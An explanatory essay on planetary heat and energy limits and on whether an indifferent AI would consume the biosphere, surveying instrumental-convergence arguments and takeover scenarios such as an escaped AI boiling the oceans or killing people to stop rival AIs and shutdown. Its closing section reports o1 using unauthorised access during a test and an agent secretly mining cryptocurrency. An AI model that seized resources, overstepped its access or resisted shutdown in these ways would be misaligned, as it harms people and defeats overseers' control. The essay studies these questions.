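The error is greatest for boiling. Climate models suggest that a steam-filled atmosphere can radiate only about 300 watts per square metre to space until the ground is hot enough to glow. The Earth already absorbs 239 watts per square metre of sunlight, so adding about 60 more, or about 30,000 terawatts over the whole planet, might eventually boil the oceans.

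### The Kelvin limit

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when growing energy use would reach this point. Nachtrieb is at MIT's business school and Smith is at the rocket company Blue Origin. They call a surface temperature of 373 kelvin the Kelvin limit, and calculate that the surface would reach it in 67 years if energy use grew by 15% a year.

If energy use starts at *D*₀ and grows at a constant rate *r*, it reaches a limit *D* after a time

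*t* = *k*/*r*, where *k* = ln(*D*/*D*₀)

For the Kelvin limit they find *k* = 10, so growth of 1% a year reaches it in 1,000 years and growth of 15% in 67. Because of the logarithm, the time depends only weakly on the size of the limit. Doubling the heat that the planet could bear would add less than five years at 15% growth.

The 67-year figure starts from the energy use of the whole world, 633 billion billion joules a year, or about 20 terawatts. But its 15% growth rate is the recent rate for electricity use by data centres, which averaged only 55 gigawatts in 2025. Energy use by steel mills, cars and boilers is not growing nearly that fast. Starting from data centres alone makes *D*₀ about 370 times smaller, which adds 5.9 to *k* and 39 years to the date, so the water would boil after about 106 years.

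A smaller error has the opposite effect. The equation gives *k* = 10.0 only if the Earth starts at 255 kelvin, its temperature without greenhouse gases. Starting from the actual temperature of 288 kelvin gives *k* = 9.3. Correcting both errors gives an answer of about 100 years.

*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, treats the starting figure as the demand of data centres alone. That figure would match the growth rate, but the paper uses a different one. The post is right that the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before its surface reached 373 kelvin. By the formula above, if data centres kept growing at 15% a year, they would warm the planet by 6 kelvin in about 80 years.

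Nobody has a good reason to expect such growth to last a century. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow it, including energy prices, better chips and a shortage of training text for AI models. In a separate simulation, they separate AI, which grows at 15%, from everything else, which grows at 2%. Solar panels cover the Earth's land by about 2100, and the deuterium in the oceans runs out by 2200. The simulation seems to leave out heat, because at that rate the oceans would have boiled decades before their deuterium ran out.

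Their main argument still holds after these corrections. The starting point was hundreds of times too high, but this moved the date by only 39 years. If the world's energy use grew by 2% a year, as was typical in the industrial era, and none of the energy came from sunlight, it would still bring the world's water to the boil in under 500 years.

### A countdown that starts from the wrong heat

Two other papers from 2026 make more alarming claims. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues that the Earth can bear only so much waste heat before its ecosystems collapse, and that AI could either push it past that limit or help it stay below by making the economy less wasteful. One example is a program that plans better routes for cargo ships, saving far more fuel than the computing uses. The paper gives no number for the limit, and it draws four possible futures as curves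 whose turning points are illustrative rather than derived from data. It correctly explains why coal and nuclear power add heat to the planet while solar and wind power mostly redirect heat that was already arriving.

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) starts from a warming of 1.2 °C and sets the limit at 1.5 °C. It estimates that warming the surface, air and upper ocean by one degree takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so the remaining 0.3 degrees would take 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth now absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. At that rate, warming would reach the limit in about six and a half years.

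Zhu and Zhu call this yearly surplus "un-emitted waste heat". Nearly all of it is sunlight that greenhouse gases keep from escaping. Waste heat from all human activity is about 3% of the surplus. Data centres release about 0.0001 watts per square metre, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the surplus. If the world's data centres doubled their power use tomorrow, the countdown would end four and a half hours sooner.

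In the paper's worst case, the growth of AI shortens the countdown to four or five years. That would take waste heat averaging 200 to 430 terawatts from the first day, at least ten times the rate at which people now use energy. Zhu and Zhu concede that AI's heat is a minor factor today, but their worst case requires it to become the main one almost immediately.

The countdown has other weaknesses. It implies that the Earth is warming by nearly half a degree per decade, well above the recent measured rate of between a quarter and a third of a degree. The 1.5 °C limit is a target that governments agreed on. Risks grow beyond it, but ecosystems would not all collapse together at that temperature. The papers provide good evidence that greenhouse warming is urgent, but almost no evidence that waste heat from AI is an urgent problem.

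### Fusion, solar power and boiling oceans

The energy in a deuterium nucleus would stay there for billions of years if nobody released it. A fusion power station turns that energy into heat. More than half of the heat is lost at the station, and the rest is converted to electricity, which also ends up as heat. The planet's surface would not otherwise have received any of this heat.

Solar panels add heat to the Earth only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. The rest of the light would have warmed the ground anyway, and the part that panels turn into electricity becomes heat elsewhere when a computer uses it. Suppose machines covered all land with panels that convert 20% of the light, producing about 5,000 terawatts of electricity. If the ground had reflected a fifth of the light and the panels reflect a twentieth, the Earth would absorb an extra 3,800 terawatts, enough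 to warm it by about 2 kelvin. Fusion power stations that turned 40% of their heat into electricity would release 12,500 terawatts of heat to supply the same amount of electricity, enough to warm the Earth by 7 kelvin.

How the heat from solar panels compares with the heat from fusion depends on the ground the panels cover. Forest is already dark, so panels that replaced it would add little heat. Panels on pale desert sand could add more heat than they produce electricity. But the warming from solar power on the ground is limited, while the warming from fusion is not. By the formula, even if the Earth absorbed all the sunlight falling on it, it would be only 26 kelvin warmer. Panels on the ground could not warm it that much, because clouds and air reflect most of the light that the Earth sends back. Balbi and Lingam point out that sunlight collected in space and sent down to the surface would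 add heat as fusion does.

The best-known story of planetary overheating is in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* summarises. An AI called Sable escapes from its makers and builds tiny factories. Its solar cells darken the sky, and crops fail. Small fusion generators then copy themselves every hour until the oceans boil and the planet is too hot for anything but machines.

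Heating the oceans to 100 °C would take about 5.5 × 10²⁶ joules, and turning them entirely to steam would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ in all. Fusing the deuterium in the water could supply more than 4,000 times the larger amount. A fleet of self-copying generators that started at one watt and doubled every hour would pass 221,000 terawatts in under two and a half days. At that power, bringing all the water to the boil would take at least 80 years, though the surface would boil sooner because deep water mixes with it slowly. To boil the oceans dry within a year, the generators would have to release over 900 times as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

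The physics of heat permits the story, but the generator is its weak point. Nobody has built a fusion power station of any size, let alone one that copies itself. The generators would also have to double in an hour, nearly 400 times faster than Binder's solar industry, which could double in 16 days at best. The roboticist Rodney Brooks dismissed the scenario to The Spectator as "crap", mainly because he thinks nobody knows how to build such an intelligence. That objection doesn't address what the AI could do to the sea if it existed.

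A hot planet would cause problems for machines too. Present chips work at up to about 100 °C and can't shed heat into surroundings as hot as they are, so ordinary data centres would fail before the water boiled. But the Landauer limit is only 30% higher at 373 kelvin than at 288, so heat alone would not stop a machine built to withstand it.

### Machines that eat living things

Yudkowsky and Soares's tiny factories resemble an earlier idea, grey goo. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined microscopic machines that build things atom by atom. He warned that machines able to copy themselves from any living matter could reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Such machines would use life as fuel, but their speed would depend on the same limit on heat.

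The nanotechnology researcher Freitas (2000) made the first detailed calculation in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, and explained why living matter would be useful to tiny self-replicating machines. The machines in Drexler's designs consist largely of diamond-like carbon. Carbon makes up 23% of a human body by weight but only 0.03% of the Earth's crust, and rock holds almost no energy that a tiny machine could use. Freitas put the energy in a square metre of life on land at about 10⁸ joules, ten times what sunlight delivers to that area in a day. Soares may well have been half-remembering this figure.

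He estimated that the simplest such machine would need about 70 million atoms. With two arms, each placing a million atoms a second, it could copy itself in about 100 seconds. The total mass then grows as

*M* = *M*₀e^(*t*/100)

with *t* in seconds. The first machine weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, and the carbon in living things would be enough for 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of copies. Growing from one to the other takes 76 times 100 seconds, a little over two hours. The fastest bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes to divide, and they are fussy about what they eat.

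Freitas then went through the things that would slow the machines down:

- Spreading from a single place on the wind would take about 30 days, though a million separate release points would cut this to 40 minutes.
- The machines might run short of sulphur, which could make copying up to 41 times slower.
- Plants would grow back, so the machines would have to remove somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of living matter a year to make headway.

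Waste heat was the most serious limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machine releases about 100 million joules, so machines that worked too fast would cook the living matter they were consuming. If the planet could get no hotter than 300 kelvin, they could multiply freely only until they weighed about 50 million tonnes, a thousandth of 1% of living matter. After that, each doubling would have to take twice as long as the last. Freitas took about 4 °C of warming as the threshold for immediate detection. Machines that kept warming to that level would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere.

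That estimate looks too long. It implies that the machines release about 5 × 10²³ joules, which is five times the energy Freitas calculated for burning the whole biosphere and over 20 times the energy in living matter according to the later census by Bar-On and colleagues. Sunlight could supply the rest, but it would have warmed the planet anyway. If the machines released only the energy stored in the living matter they consumed, they could finish in about 26 days with the same warming.

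However, people would notice warming far smaller than 4 °C. Even with the smaller amount of heat, the machines would need about ten months to keep the warming to half a degree, and satellites that photograph the land every day would show forests disappearing well before the machines finished.

In a reply to Freitas, Peter McCluskey suggested two ways around the heat limit. The machines could pump heat away from the places where they were feeding to places they had already stripped. Or they could kill living things by cutting them into small pieces and digest the pieces later, so that everything would be dead before most of the heat was released. The second suggestion is hard to answer because the heat limit applies to releasing energy, and killing something takes very little energy.

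Early warning also helps only if someone can act on it. Freitas expected defenders to have comparable machines. An AI that had already taken control of the world's factories would have less reason to hide.

The larger doubt is whether anyone could build these machines. Freitas thought it would take a long, deliberate effort and that they were very unlikely to arise by accident. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that the method would fail because the machines' arms would be too thick to place single atoms in a crowded space, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that enzymes, the molecules that build living cells, do precise chemistry without such arms. Both were partly right. Cells prove that small machines can copy themselves, but they work in water and can use only certain nutrients, and nobody has made a diamond-based equivalent.

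*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) adds that real machines would wear out or suffer damage after a limited number of copies, whereas the simple formula assumes they last forever. Designers could also leave out a part the machine needs to copy itself unaided. The book reports that Drexler called such a system "autoproductive". Leaving out the part would prevent accidents, but it would not stop an AI that set out to build the dangerous version.

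### Taking the land

Drexler's book also gives a warning that gets less attention than the one about gray goo. He wrote that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could out-compete real plants and crowd the biosphere with foliage that nothing can eat. Solar panels are already that efficient, and only factories and robots would be needed to spread them.

A plant under an opaque panel gets no light, so grass would use up its reserves within weeks or months. The machines would have to fell any trees before laying the panels. Present solar farms do much less harm because grass grows and sheep can graze in the gaps between the rows, but the plastic film in Binder's design would lie flat on the ground without gaps.

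Machines could begin where little grows, such as the Sahara. It covers about 9 million square kilometres, and at 40 watts per square metre it could supply 360 terawatts, 18 times the energy people use now. That might be enough for a slow-growing economy for a long time, but a fast-growing one would soon need more land. After filling the Sahara, it would need all the world's land within four more doublings. Those would take nearly six years at 17 months each, or about two months at 16 days each.

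People would starve long before they ran out of oxygen. The world's grain stores would last a few months, but the atmosphere contains more than a million billion tonnes of oxygen, enough for everyone now alive to breathe for hundreds of thousands of years. The dead plants would use up little of it as they rotted, and most of their energy would go to bacteria and fungi rather than to machines.

If an AI covered only land with solar panels, much of the life in the sea would survive. About half of all plant growth takes place there, so the AI would damage the biosphere but not destroy it.

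### Taking the light

Machines that collected light above the ground would put the sea at risk too. The solar cells in the story about Sable could be light. At 100 grams per square metre, the weight of Binder's film, enough cells to shade the entire Earth would weigh about 51 billion tonnes, roughly what the world's coal mines produce in six years. Keeping them in the air would be harder. Freitas considered floating machines that copy themselves out of air and sunlight until they blot out the Sun. Drexler's designs would grow slowly this way, because they need silicon and sulphur, which are very scarce in air. But Freitas thought it possible in theory, though very difficult, to build such machines almost entirely from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. These could copy themselves in between 15 minutes and three hours, depending on their size.

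A small loss of sunlight can ruin harvests. The volcano Tambora erupted in 1815 and spread a haze that cooled the northern summer by roughly half a degree on average. Snow fell in New England in June 1816, and crops failed there and across much of Europe. By the same fourth-root formula, the Earth cools by half a degree if it loses 0.7% of its sunlight, and by 7.5 degrees if it loses 10%, which is more than the difference between today's climate and the last ice age.

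The most ambitious way to take the light is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors around the Sun that captures much or all of its output. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed it in 1960. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation could build one out of the planet Mercury. Robots would mine the planet, turn the material into thin mirrors and launch them into orbit. The first mirrors would supply power to mine material for more. Each round of mining, manufacturing and launching takes five years in their plan. The captured energy grows so fast that the work would be finished in 31 years, with most of the material moved in the last four.

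The mirrors would weigh about 1.65 × 10²³ kilograms, half of Mercury's mass. Launching a kilogram takes about 10 million joules, so launching them all would take about 1.65 × 10³⁰ joules. Burning all life on Earth would supply about one 75-millionth of that. The finished swarm would deliver about 10²⁶ watts of useful power and could supply the launch energy in under five hours.

On this schedule, people on Earth would notice almost nothing for 27 years. Sunlight would fall by a few per cent in the 28th year, already enough to ruin harvests, and almost all of it would disappear over the following two or three years. The collectors would surround the Sun on all sides at Mercury's distance, so they would also intercept the light bound for Earth.

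*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* describes the paper as exploratory engineering, the study of things that physics may allow although nobody can yet build them, so the figure of 31 years is not a forecast. It also calls such work fun but easy to criticise. One difficulty is heat. Launching most of the material in four years would take around 170 million watts for every square metre of Mercury's surface. If the launchers lost 1% of this as heat into the ground, the surface would have to reach about 2,300 kelvin to radiate it away, which is hot enough to melt rock. Keeping the ground below 1,000 kelvin with the same percentage loss would stretch the launches to about 120 years. Better launchers would shorten this, but the last four years of the plan, when the Earth would go dark, are still its least plausible part.

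How cold the Earth would become depends on where the swarm sends its waste heat. If none of it reached the Earth, the land would freeze within weeks and the surface of the oceans within a year or two, but the deep water would take centuries to freeze. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, about two-thirds of the captured energy immediately becomes waste heat. If the swarm radiated this heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about 227 watts per square metre of infrared, nearly as much as the 239 it now absorbs from the Sun. The air would absorb much of the infrared before it reached the ground, so the surface would probably still be well below freezing.

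Plants could not live on this heat, because photosynthesis needs visible light or infrared just beyond it. Collectors at several hundred degrees would emit radiation with wavelengths several times too long. Only microbes that live on chemicals from rocks, deep underground or around sea-floor vents, would have an energy supply that did not depend on the Sun. A gap in the swarm would let daylight reach the Earth and would lose the builders very little energy, so whether they left one would depend on their goals.

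## Whether an indifferent AI would take living matter or spare it

An indifferent AI is a capable AI system that gives human and other life no weight in its goals, for or against. It would not protect a forest for the forest's sake or burn one out of spite. What it did to living things would depend on what it could get from them, and several writers on AI safety conclude that it would take everything. Their argument has four steps:

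1. The AI has goals, and it acts on the world to achieve them.
2. More resources would help with almost any goal.
3. Living things contain or occupy resources that are worth more to the AI than the effort of taking them.
4. Since the AI gives life no weight, it has no reason to hold back.

The second step comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In a talk of March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he argued that almost all goals are easier to achieve with more of the basic resources, which he listed as space, time, free energy and matter. His chess-playing robot would also resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off. Omohundro calls these drives, and the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines them as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later introduced the usual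 name, instrumental convergence, for the idea that agents with very different final goals converge on the same means, such as survival and resources.

### A formal model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into mathematics. Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region. An action may use up resources or produce them, and the agent can spend resources from one region in another. How well the agent does depends only on the final state *s* of each region:

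*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent always picks the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if that region adds the same amount to the total whatever happens there.

The model also needs a way to describe taking that pays for itself. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that may borrow resources but gives them all back and produces something extra. Building a solar panel is an example, because the panel eventually repays the energy that went into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about an agent and a region that offers a cheap lunch:

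- If the agent is indifferent to the region, and its best plan leaves enough resources idle to pay for the cheap lunch, then at least one equally good plan takes from the region.
- If the region's resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every best plan takes them.
- The same is true of an agent that does care about the region, provided that it gains more elsewhere than any change in the region could matter to it.

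A toy example illustrates the second theorem. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in one region, which reads 0000, and is indifferent to another, which reads 1011. Using only its own region, it can burn two bits to flip the other two, leaving two 1s. If it burns the whole of the other region, it can flip all four of its own bits.

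An agent that cares about both regions also changes the second one. It wants 1s there too, so it flips the 0 or burns it. Either way, people who lived in that region and liked the pattern 1011 would lose it.

The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect them to seem trivial to anyone who already agrees with Omohundro. The model is more useful for showing what the conclusion depends on. Its agent foresees the result of every plan, which no real system can do, and stands outside the world it acts on. The model also leaves out direct effects between regions, such as a forest's effect on rainfall in the next valley. Because only the final state counts, the agent has no reason to hurry, so the model can't predict which resources it would take first.

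### Soares's test

In 2023 Soares argued that whether an indifferent AI would take living matter for energy depends on whether the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect. Skeptics often point out that life holds little energy compared with the Sun, but Soares considers this the wrong comparison because the AI could take both. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find it implausible that collecting the Earth's living matter would take more energy than it yields.

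Wood can deliver about ten times as much energy to a data centre as it takes to cut, chip and haul. Most living matter in the sea would probably take more energy to collect than it yields. Even if all of it were in the top 200 metres, the living matter in each cubic metre of water would hold only about 3,400 joules, enough to lift that water 35 centimetres. Pumping the water through a filter fine enough to catch plankton could easily take more. Microbes in deep rock would be even harder to collect. But plants hold about four-fifths of all living carbon, so most of the biosphere's energy is in matter that would yield more energy than it takes to collect.

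The test doesn't account for what else the machines could do, such as building solar panels instead of cutting and burning a forest. The formal model does, because a "cheap lunch" can use only resources that the best plan leaves idle. An indifferent AI might therefore leave a forest standing for years while it had better uses for its machines, and burn it when no better uses remained.

Soares argues that an AI that wants as many galaxies as possible would have reason to hurry, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Starting its expansion into space even slightly earlier could let it reach more of them. But burning the biosphere would save the AI time only if a shortage of energy were delaying it, and coal could provide much the same boost.

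### What it would cost to spare the Earth's sunlight

Yudkowsky used a different calculation in 2024 to answer people who argued that the Solar System is so large that superintelligent machines would leave the Earth alone. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius *R* at a distance *d*, and its share of the Sun's light is

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or less than a two-billionth. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose that share of its income by letting the Earth keep its daylight. Yudkowsky compared this with asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman who then had about $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he doesn't hand $77 to everyone who might like it. In Yudkowsky's view, an indifferent AI would refuse too, because a low price is a reason to buy something only for a buyer who wants it.

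Yudkowsky's share is the least sunlight the AI would have to give up to keep the Earth lit. Light reaches the Earth from every part of the Sun's face, so a gap in a shell of collectors has to be wide enough for the whole face to be visible from the Earth. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, that gap would be about 430,000 kilometres in radius and would let through 14 millionths of the Sun's light, some 30,000 times Yudkowsky's share. Arnault's equivalent payment would rise to $2.3 million. The AI could recover most of the difference by placing more collectors farther out to catch the light that misses the Earth.

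To keep Earth habitable, the builders of a Dyson swarm would have to let sunlight reach it and also direct their collectors' waste heat away from it. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, normal sunlight and the collectors' waste heat together would make Earth's surface about 52 kelvin hotter than it is now, by the fourth-root formula.

This affects how much an AI would need to care about life before it spared the Earth. An AI that gives life no weight at all would still give up nothing to spare it.

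### Turchin's estimate

Alexey Turchin, who writes about risks to human survival, estimated what people's atoms would be worth to an AI. He assumed that the AI could use only the Solar System, wanted only atoms, and valued them in proportion to their mass. All human bodies together weigh about 5 × 10¹¹ kilograms and the planets about 2.6 × 10²⁷, so human bodies make up about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the mass the AI could use.

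People also need somewhere to live. Turchin supposed that the AI moved everyone to a space station with a thousand times their mass. That would take 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the planets' mass. If the AI needed a billion seconds, or about 30 years, to turn all the planets into spacecraft, building the station would delay it by 0.2 milliseconds.

Even this delay means a loss for an AI that intends to spread through the universe. Turchin estimated that leaving 0.2 milliseconds later could put about a thousand stars, of perhaps 10²⁴, out of reach.

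| What the AI spares | Share it gives up |
|---|---|
| Human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the planets' mass |
| Everyone, on a space station | 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the planets' mass |
| The Earth's sunlight, at the least | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output |
| The Earth's sunlight, through a simple gap | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output |
| The whole Earth, untouched | 0.2% of the planets' mass |

How much an AI would give up by sparing life therefore depends on which resources are scarce and how much it spares. Keeping people alive requires giving up far less than leaving the planet intact, so an AI might preserve people and still take apart the planet they live on.

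Turchin's estimate is for an AI that can already take planets apart. He expects the atoms on the Earth's surface to be worth much more to a young AI, which could reach no others and could use organic matter as a good source of carbon and energy. He thinks the value of human atoms would then fall quickly as the AI grew.

### Whether a little concern would be enough

If an AI would give up so little by sparing the Earth, it might do so even with only slight concern for life. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that superintelligent AI could well end up caring a little about people. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers human extinction unlikely even if a misaligned AI takes over, partly for the same reason. He compares the AI to humans, who probably wouldn't kill every member of an alien species they met.

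The third theorem supports the reasoning about how much an AI would give up by sparing the Earth. An agent takes a region's resources only if they are worth more to it than the region itself. If the Earth's sunlight would add less than a billionth to everything else the AI has, the AI would spare a living Earth if it valued it at only about a billionth of the rest.

A smaller allowance might still save people. An AI that devoted a trillionth of the Sun's output to living things would give them about 380 terawatts, 19 times the energy people use now. That could light enough greenhouses to feed everyone. But it is about 1/450 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so most of the biosphere would die.

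Soares replies that giving an AI even a tiny amount of the right kind of concern is almost as hard as aligning it completely, and that nobody knows how to do either. Yudkowsky's comparison with Arnault drew the objection that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, over a million times the $77, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for good causes would have been right. Yudkowsky answers that rich people give to causes they choose, and that an AI would have countless other uses for its spare sunlight.

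An AI's slight concern might also be for the wrong thing. If it had a weak preference for happy people, it might keep a few in a small enclosure, or replace them with something that met its idea of happiness using fewer resources. Similarly, the agent in the toy example rewrites the second region even though it cares about it.

Christiano and Greenblatt are right that exact indifference is a special case. Developers train AI systems on human writing and then on human approval, which probably gives the systems some disposition towards people. But whether that disposition would lead them to leave people and forests as they are depends on their training, and we can't infer it from how easily they could get energy from sunlight.

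### Goals that are soon satisfied

Many goals need very few resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Gathering resources would only delay the delivery. A machine that needed only one gigawatt could run indefinitely on about 200 square kilometres of solar farm, with batteries for the night, and would not need the world's forests.

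Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt that an AI would settle for modest resources. If a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Training on hard problems rewards persistence. An AI with a hundred goals would keep seeking energy if more energy could always advance even one of them a little further. An AI that wanted to avoid effort might build a more ambitious machine to do its work. Even an AI with a modest goal could use extra resources to make success more certain.

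The commercial argument is good evidence that companies will build AI that works hard at the tasks they set. It is weaker evidence that such AI will seek unlimited energy for purposes of its own, since a system can work persistently at a task and stop when the task is done. But even if most powerful AI systems stop there, one with an open-ended goal may be enough to take whatever the others leave, including the forests.

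### Information and trade

Living things might be worth more to an AI alive than burned for energy. Their chemistry is the product of billions of years of evolution, and an AI interested in science or engineering could learn a great deal from it. However, it could keep that information in tissue samples without sparing the forests. One-gram samples from each of the roughly nine million species of plants, animals, fungi and similar organisms would weigh about nine tonnes in total. The samples would not preserve the way species live together, so an AI that wanted to understand this would have to study it before destroying the ecosystems.

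An indifferent AI might also spare people because it could gain from trading with them. J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser have argued that trade and cooperation help with almost any goal, so capable machines will trade and cooperate for the same reason that they gather resources. Humans similarly protect bees because they pollinate crops.

Some writers appeal to comparative advantage as a reason for an AI to trade with humans rather than take what they have. This is the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more cheaply. But the principle shows only that trade can be better than no trade, not that it is better than taking the other country's land. Likewise, in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, a powerful agent trades only as long as trade brings it more than force would.

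An AI that took land by force might use the cropland that feeds people to generate electricity instead. The world has about 1,900 square metres of cropland per person. An ordinary solar farm on that area would produce about 9.5 kilowatts, enough to run five brain-scale systems on H100 chips by Carlsmith's middle estimate, or more than a thousand at Ho and colleagues' limit for conventional chips. To be worth feeding, a person would have to do something for the AI that those systems could not. Most horses stopped being worth feeding for their work once tractors and cars could do it. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and 3 million in 1960, and people kept most of the remaining ones because they liked them.

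Turchin suggests that an AI might also keep some people alive, or store their minds, to trade with any AI it later met that wanted them. Other writers think it might spare its creators to show such an AI that it could be trusted. These ideas give an AI a reason to preserve people even if it doesn't care about them, and doing so would use very little of its resources. But they depend on guesses about what unknown machines would value.

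### While people still run the power stations

If an AI attacked humanity, people would resist, and other AI systems might stop trusting one that killed its trading partners. Matthew Barnett, who debated the point with Yudkowsky's supporters, noted that even small drawbacks would deter an AI if they outweighed the benefit. The benefit of taking people's atoms is tiny because almost any other matter would do. Barnett observed that the United States could easily conquer Costa Rica but has no reason to.

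Today, people would be far more useful to an AI alive than as fuel. Burning the entire human population would generate enough electricity to run the world's data centres for about a year. But those data centres depend every day on people who operate power stations, repair cooling pumps and deliver gas. Their chips come from factories that need thousands of specialised suppliers, and machines cannot yet replace all of these workers. An AI that killed them for fuel would soon run out of electricity, with most of the fuel still unburned.

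Yudkowsky's supporters reply that a superintelligent AI would wait until it no longer needed people. They say it could then use an engineered virus or tiny machines to kill everyone before anyone could fight back, with almost no effort. This assumes technology that doesn't exist, though an AI with robot factories could presumably do without some of it. By then the AI would also have much larger sources of energy, so it would gain less from burning people. Nobody knows whether the effort of an attack would shrink faster than the benefit.

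Barnett's argument applies more strongly to people than to other living things. Trees don't resist, and people have cleared forests for thousands of years with little fear of the consequences. An AI that cleared forests would face opposition only from people who depended on the land, and it could begin where few people live.

### Whether goals lead to seeking resources at all

Several philosophers doubt the second step of the argument. Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. An AI likewise has to weigh the drawbacks and risks of gathering resources, and what counts as a drawback depends on its goals.

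Gallow tests the idea with decision theory. He gives each way the world could turn out a random number for how much the AI wants it, then asks which actions a rational AI with those desires would be likely to prefer. He finds that the AI is biased towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more options later. He finds no general bias towards gathering resources.

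Gallow's result is hard to apply to an indifferent AI, because almost no AI with completely random desires is indifferent to forests. It is as likely to want them gone for its own sake as to want them preserved, and these preferences can cancel out the usefulness of the wood. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get the opposite result because they assume that the agent doesn't care about the region at all. Critics of Gallow reply that an AI with random desires about the distant future would still want control over it, and would gather resources early to get it. Neither random desires nor complete indifference to the region describes a trained system.

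Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but distinguishes this from the stronger claims that many intelligent agents will pursue power and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want money but would not rob a bank for it, even if they could get away with it, because they also value fairness and other people's welfare. Thorstad argues that anyone making the last claim must show that AI systems will care about such things far less than people do. He finds that neither the usual informal arguments nor the leading mathematical theorems show this.

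An indifferent AI meets Thorstad's condition by definition, so his argument is about how likely anyone is to build one. He thinks it unlikely, and cites the moral understanding of language models as evidence. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. The exchange shows that the model could recognise an atrocity, but a chatbot's answer about an imaginary plan is weak evidence of how a far more capable system would act on a real one.

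Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the claim that they will contains some truth but may have little predictive value, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they bring. For example, burning a forest would give an AI electricity now but take away wood, carbon and perhaps human cooperation later. Whether burning the forest or sparing it brings more power depends on what the AI is trying to do.

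### Removing people as rivals

Soares also has an argument unrelated to energy. People who have built one superintelligent AI could build another that might threaten the first, and they might also try to switch the first one off. An AI could decide to remove people for these reasons even if it could get no energy from their bodies or from the sunlight on their land. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists preventing rival AIs among the ways an AI's plans could kill everyone, alongside using up the oxygen and releasing too much waste heat.

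The argument concerns people and what they can build, so it gives an AI no reason to harm a rainforest. It doesn't clearly require killing people either. An AI that controlled the chip factories and data centres could stop anyone from building a rival, much as governments restrict access to enriched uranium. Soares thinks killing people would probably be easier than securing everything against whatever they might build next, but that depends on how far ahead the AI is. An AI that is only slightly ahead faces a greater threat from people but is less able to remove them, while one that is far ahead could disarm them with little effort.

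If an AI killed everyone for this reason, the forests might outlast people for a while. They would survive in the long run only if the AI never wanted their land, or if it valued nature more than it valued people. Some participants in the debate consider this possible, because conservation is a common human ideal and fairly simple to learn, but even they put the chance at about 1%.

### What present AI systems have done

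Some AI systems have already acquired resources that nobody told them to take. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI asked its model o1 to break into a program and retrieve a secret text, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found an unprotected control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. OpenAI saw elements of instrumental convergence in this, since the model had gained extra access as a means to its assigned goal.

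At the end of 2025, researchers linked to Alibaba reported a case closer to Omohundro's prediction. During training, an AI agent used some of its assigned processors to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to a computer outside its test environment, though its tasks required neither. Mining turns computing power and electricity into money, which can buy more of both, but the report did not establish that the agent had any lasting plan for the proceeds. According to The Argument, some other agents have obtained money more openly, by persuading people to give them large amounts.

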